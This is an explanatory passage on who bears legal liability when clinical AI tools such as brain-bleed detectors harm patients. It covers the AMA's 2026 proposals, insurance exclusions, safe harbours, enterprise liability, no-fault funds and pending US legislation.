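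Explicit AI exclusions have appeared in other kinds of business insurance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A developer whose policy has such an exclusion might not be covered by it if its language model suggested a wrong diagnosis. A program that only flags bleeds would probably not be excluded, because it doesn't generate text or images. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that include professional liability, the kind software companies buy. These changes don't affect a doctor's malpractice policy, but they could leave a developer's indemnity uninsured.

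Price and colleagues, who published an analysis of physician liability in 2019, suggested that doctors check with their malpractice insurers, according to AuntMinnie. A doctor could ask whether her policy covers a chatbot that the FDA has not reviewed, and whether the insurer plans to add an AI exclusion at renewal. She should get the answers in writing.

Insurers could reward careful use of AI by charging less to hospitals that test their tools and audit the AI advice their clinicians accept. Insurers probably have too few claims to set such prices accurately, given the lack of published verdicts.

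Doctors rarely pay malpractice judgments themselves because they are insured. But a claim still takes up a doctor's time and causes worry, and American insurers must report any payment made on the doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals check before hiring. Moving liability could therefore change how doctors behave even if it doesn't affect what they pay.

### What the AMA proposes

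The AMA published four documents on responsibility for AI in the autumn of 2026. The first, on 13 October, was its framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its central principle, which Kallur quotes, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, providers should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

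For a program that detects brain bleeds, this would make the developer liable for a faulty update, the hospital for a badly chosen threshold, and the radiologist for images she never opened. It is harder to apply when all three contributed to the same missed bleed.

On 29 October the AMA released an issue brief on liability, which its press page describes as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya,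 2026).

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy that calls for new laws. Combining the accounts of Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, it asks legislators to:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation
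- make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient
- make hospitals, insurers and other organisations responsible if they require the use of a product that causes a harmful error
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

An AMA policy from 2019, which a 2026 AMA resolution reprints, already called for developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to carry liability insurance and assigned liability to anyone who mandates the use of AI in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk. But according to Imaging Technology News, a later set of AMA principles called only for physicians' liability to be limited and to follow current legal approaches. The November policy calls for laws that would change those approaches.

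On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the fourth document, the proceedings of a joint forum. The announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities. They may struggle to agree on liability, because the federation's 2024 position is that physicians are accountable for harm from their use of AI. A law that protected doctors only from lawsuits would still leave state boards free to discipline them.

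### Which rules reward checking?

A liability rule encourages a radiologist to check a tool's advice only if checking puts her in a better legal position than not checking. The table compares four proposals with present American law. It assumes that the patient was harmed, and the last column applies whether the radiologist accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

| Rule | Accepts wrong advice without checking | Rejects right advice without checking | Checks carefully but is still wrong |
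|---|---|---|---|
| Present negligence law | Radiologist probably liable | Radiologist probably liable | Radiologist usually not liable |
| AMA protections, if unconditional | Radiologist protected | Radiologist protected | Radiologist protected |
| Safe harbour for a documented check | Radiologist has no special protection | Radiologist has no special protection | Radiologist protected |
| Enterprise liability | Hospital probably liable | Hospital probably liable | Hospital usually not liable |
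| No-fault fund | Fund pays | Fund pays | Fund pays |

In theory, current law rewards clinicians for checking AI output, but the reward is less certain in practice because mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly when they missed a bleed that an AI tool had flagged.

The AMA's protections would remove that pressure to accept every flag. Without conditions, though, they would also remove the legal reason to check them, because a radiologist would be equally protected whether she always followed the tool, always ignored it or chose carefully between its reading and her own.

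The effect of this protection therefore depends on what "as intended" means. If it means only using the tool on the right kind of patient, a radiologist could accept its output without looking at the scan and still be protected. If the instructions describe the tool as an adjunct to her own reading, using it as intended means reading the whole scan. The second meaning is better for patients, but a developer could exploit it by writing instructions so demanding that no busy radiologist could follow them, leaving physicians with the liability they have now.

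Protecting doctors who reject a tool's advice raises a similar problem. Protection makes sense for a radiologist who compared the area the tool flagged with an earlier scan, but not for one who switched off the alerts. A law could require doctors to record their reasons for rejecting advice, but it should also require reasons for a sample of the advice they accept. Otherwise, accepting advice would again be easier than rejecting it.

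Making organisations liable for the tools they require would give them a good reason to test those tools first. This fits cases in which the doctor can't prevent the harm, such as the AMA's example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that she can't verify. But a radiologist who is required to run a program on every head CT can still disagree with it. If hospitals had to pay for every error of a mandatory tool, they might call it optional and still complain when doctors ignored it. The AMA found that 85% of physicians want a say in decisions about adopting AI, and involving them would probably expose some unsuitable tools earlier.

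Making developers liable for defects would encourage them to test and update their tools, but it could also lead to more false alarms, because patients are more likely to sue over a missed bleed than over a false alarm. For example, the earlier tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If its developer lowered the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity and specificity fell to 85%, then in 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, the tool would find 5 more bleeds and raise 90 more false alarms. Only 41% of its flags would be correct, down from 67%. Radiologists would have to dismiss the extra false alarms, and they might start dismissing correct flags too.

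Disclosure helps clinicians check a tool if it covers the tool's errors on patients like theirs. In TechNation, a speaker for the AMA noted that tools outside FDA regulation, such as chatbots, face very few transparency requirements. Hospitals often have the least information about these tools. Compulsory insurance mainly ensures that injured patients get paid, though an insurer might also require testing before selling a policy. A law requiring insurance would have to specify an amount, since "adequate" cover could mean $1 million for one company and $100 million for another. It would also have to address insurers that exclude AI from coverage.

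### Hospitals, device makers and patients

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because the systems' inner workings make flaws hard to identify. This argument is fair for a fault hidden in the model, but weaker for one that appears only on a single hospital's scanners, since that hospital has the scans and the final diagnoses. In February 2026 the American Hospital Association urged the federal health department to remove regulatory barriers to AI and adopt policies that ensure its safe use.

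AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes requirements to monitor products after they go on sale if those requirements add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Matching monitoring to risk is sensible, but too little monitoring would leave clinicians with outdated error rates and patients' lawyers with less evidence of a defect.

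Patients' lawyers have good reason to sue makers when a product is defective. Medical Economics cites patients' lawsuits against Philips over its recalled breathing machines and predicts similar claims about AI devices. In January 2026 families settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). Those cases did not involve diagnostic tools, and a settlement doesn't establish that a developer was liable.

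The AMA's proposal could harm patients if lawmakers adopted only half of it. If a state protected physicians but its courts still didn't treat software as a product, a patient could lose her claim against the doctor without gaining a workable one against the developer. Legislators could avoid this by protecting physicians only when the patient can claim against someone else who is insured.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes dividing responsibility by task. Developers would be responsible for their design and performance claims, health systems for local validation and training, and clinicians for verifying advice in proportion to its risk and documenting when they rely on or override it. Of the proposals to share liability, this comes closest to rewarding selective reliance, because it asks clinicians to document both choices. If all the parties failed to meet their responsibilities,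 a court would still have to decide how much each owed.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from liability if they follow specified steps. For radiologists, the steps could be to record a first opinion, look again at any disputed finding and write down the reason for the final decision. A radiologist who did this would be protected whether she followed the tool or overrode it.

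Maine tried something similar in the 1990s, when it let doctors in a few specialties, including radiology, defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines. Doctors rarely used the defence. A rule for AI could also go largely unused if its steps were too vague to settle a case or too slow for a busy department.

A safe harbour could also reward clinicians for documenting their work well rather than for reading images carefully. Software can record that a radiologist opened a slice for ten seconds, but not whether she examined it. Regulators would have to revise the required steps as tools changed. Even so, a safe harbour is probably the best way to protect individual clinicians, because it doesn't protect those who don't check.

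### Enterprise liability and no-fault compensation

Under enterprise liability, the patient sues the organisation instead of the clinician. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for this in the 1990s, long before hospitals had machine-learning tools. Patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs already sue the federal government instead of the doctor, and NHS patients usually sue the trust.

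The idea suits AI because a hospital chooses the tool, sets the threshold, arranges how scans are read and can measure its clinicians' over-reliance and under-reliance. A single radiologist can do little of this. The hospital also pays for mistakes across thousands of scans, so it would benefit from reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The hospital might instead order its radiologists to follow every flag, because missed bleeds cost it more in court than unnecessary scans. Many American radiologists work for independent groups, so a hospital would be paying for the mistakes of people it has little power to supervise. The developer would have no extra reason to improve its tool unless the hospital could recover money from it, which depends on the warranties, caps and indemnities in their contract.

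No-fault compensation pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose. A fund for injuries involving AI could spare patients having to prove whether the software or the radiologist caused the harm. Clinicians might also report errors more readily if their reports couldn't be used to sue them.

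A missed diagnosis fits such a fund less well than an injury from a procedure, because the disease causes at least some of the harm. Sweden's scheme deals with this by basing compensation on whether an experienced specialist would have made the right diagnosis. An AI fund would also have to decide whether to assume that the specialist had the tool's advice.

If every hospital pays the same fee per scan, a fund also weakens the financial incentive to check the AI's results. Suppose two hospitals each perform 100,000 scans, and the fund pays $100,000 for each injury. A careful hospital has 5 injuries and a careless one has 15, so the fund needs $2 million, or $10 per scan. With a flat fee, each hospital pays $1 million. If fees depended on past injuries, the careful hospital might pay $500,000 and the careless one $1.5 million. The fund would have to average injuries over several years, though,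 because a small hospital could have a bad year by chance.

### Bills and new laws

No legislature seems to have enacted the AMA's November policy, and bills already before Congress take opposing approaches. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would create a safe harbour for developers whose tools doctors and other professionals use. Developers would have to publish documents describing each model and its known limitations, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

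The bill would reward disclosure, which could help clinicians judge a tool, but it would leave them and their hospitals with more of the liability. If a developer would otherwise have owed 60% of a $1 million judgment, the hospital might have to pay that $600,000 in some states. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient might never receive that money.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. The bill is closer to the AMA's position on defective tools, but it contains no general protection for physicians. Neither bill appears to have become law.

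States have mostly kept people responsible for AI. Some now run trial programmes that allow AI-supported prescribing with defined human oversight, but according to Holland & Knight, states still expect licensed humans to be accountable. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A radiologist sued there could still argue that she had read the scan carefully, and a developer could argue that its program was not defective.
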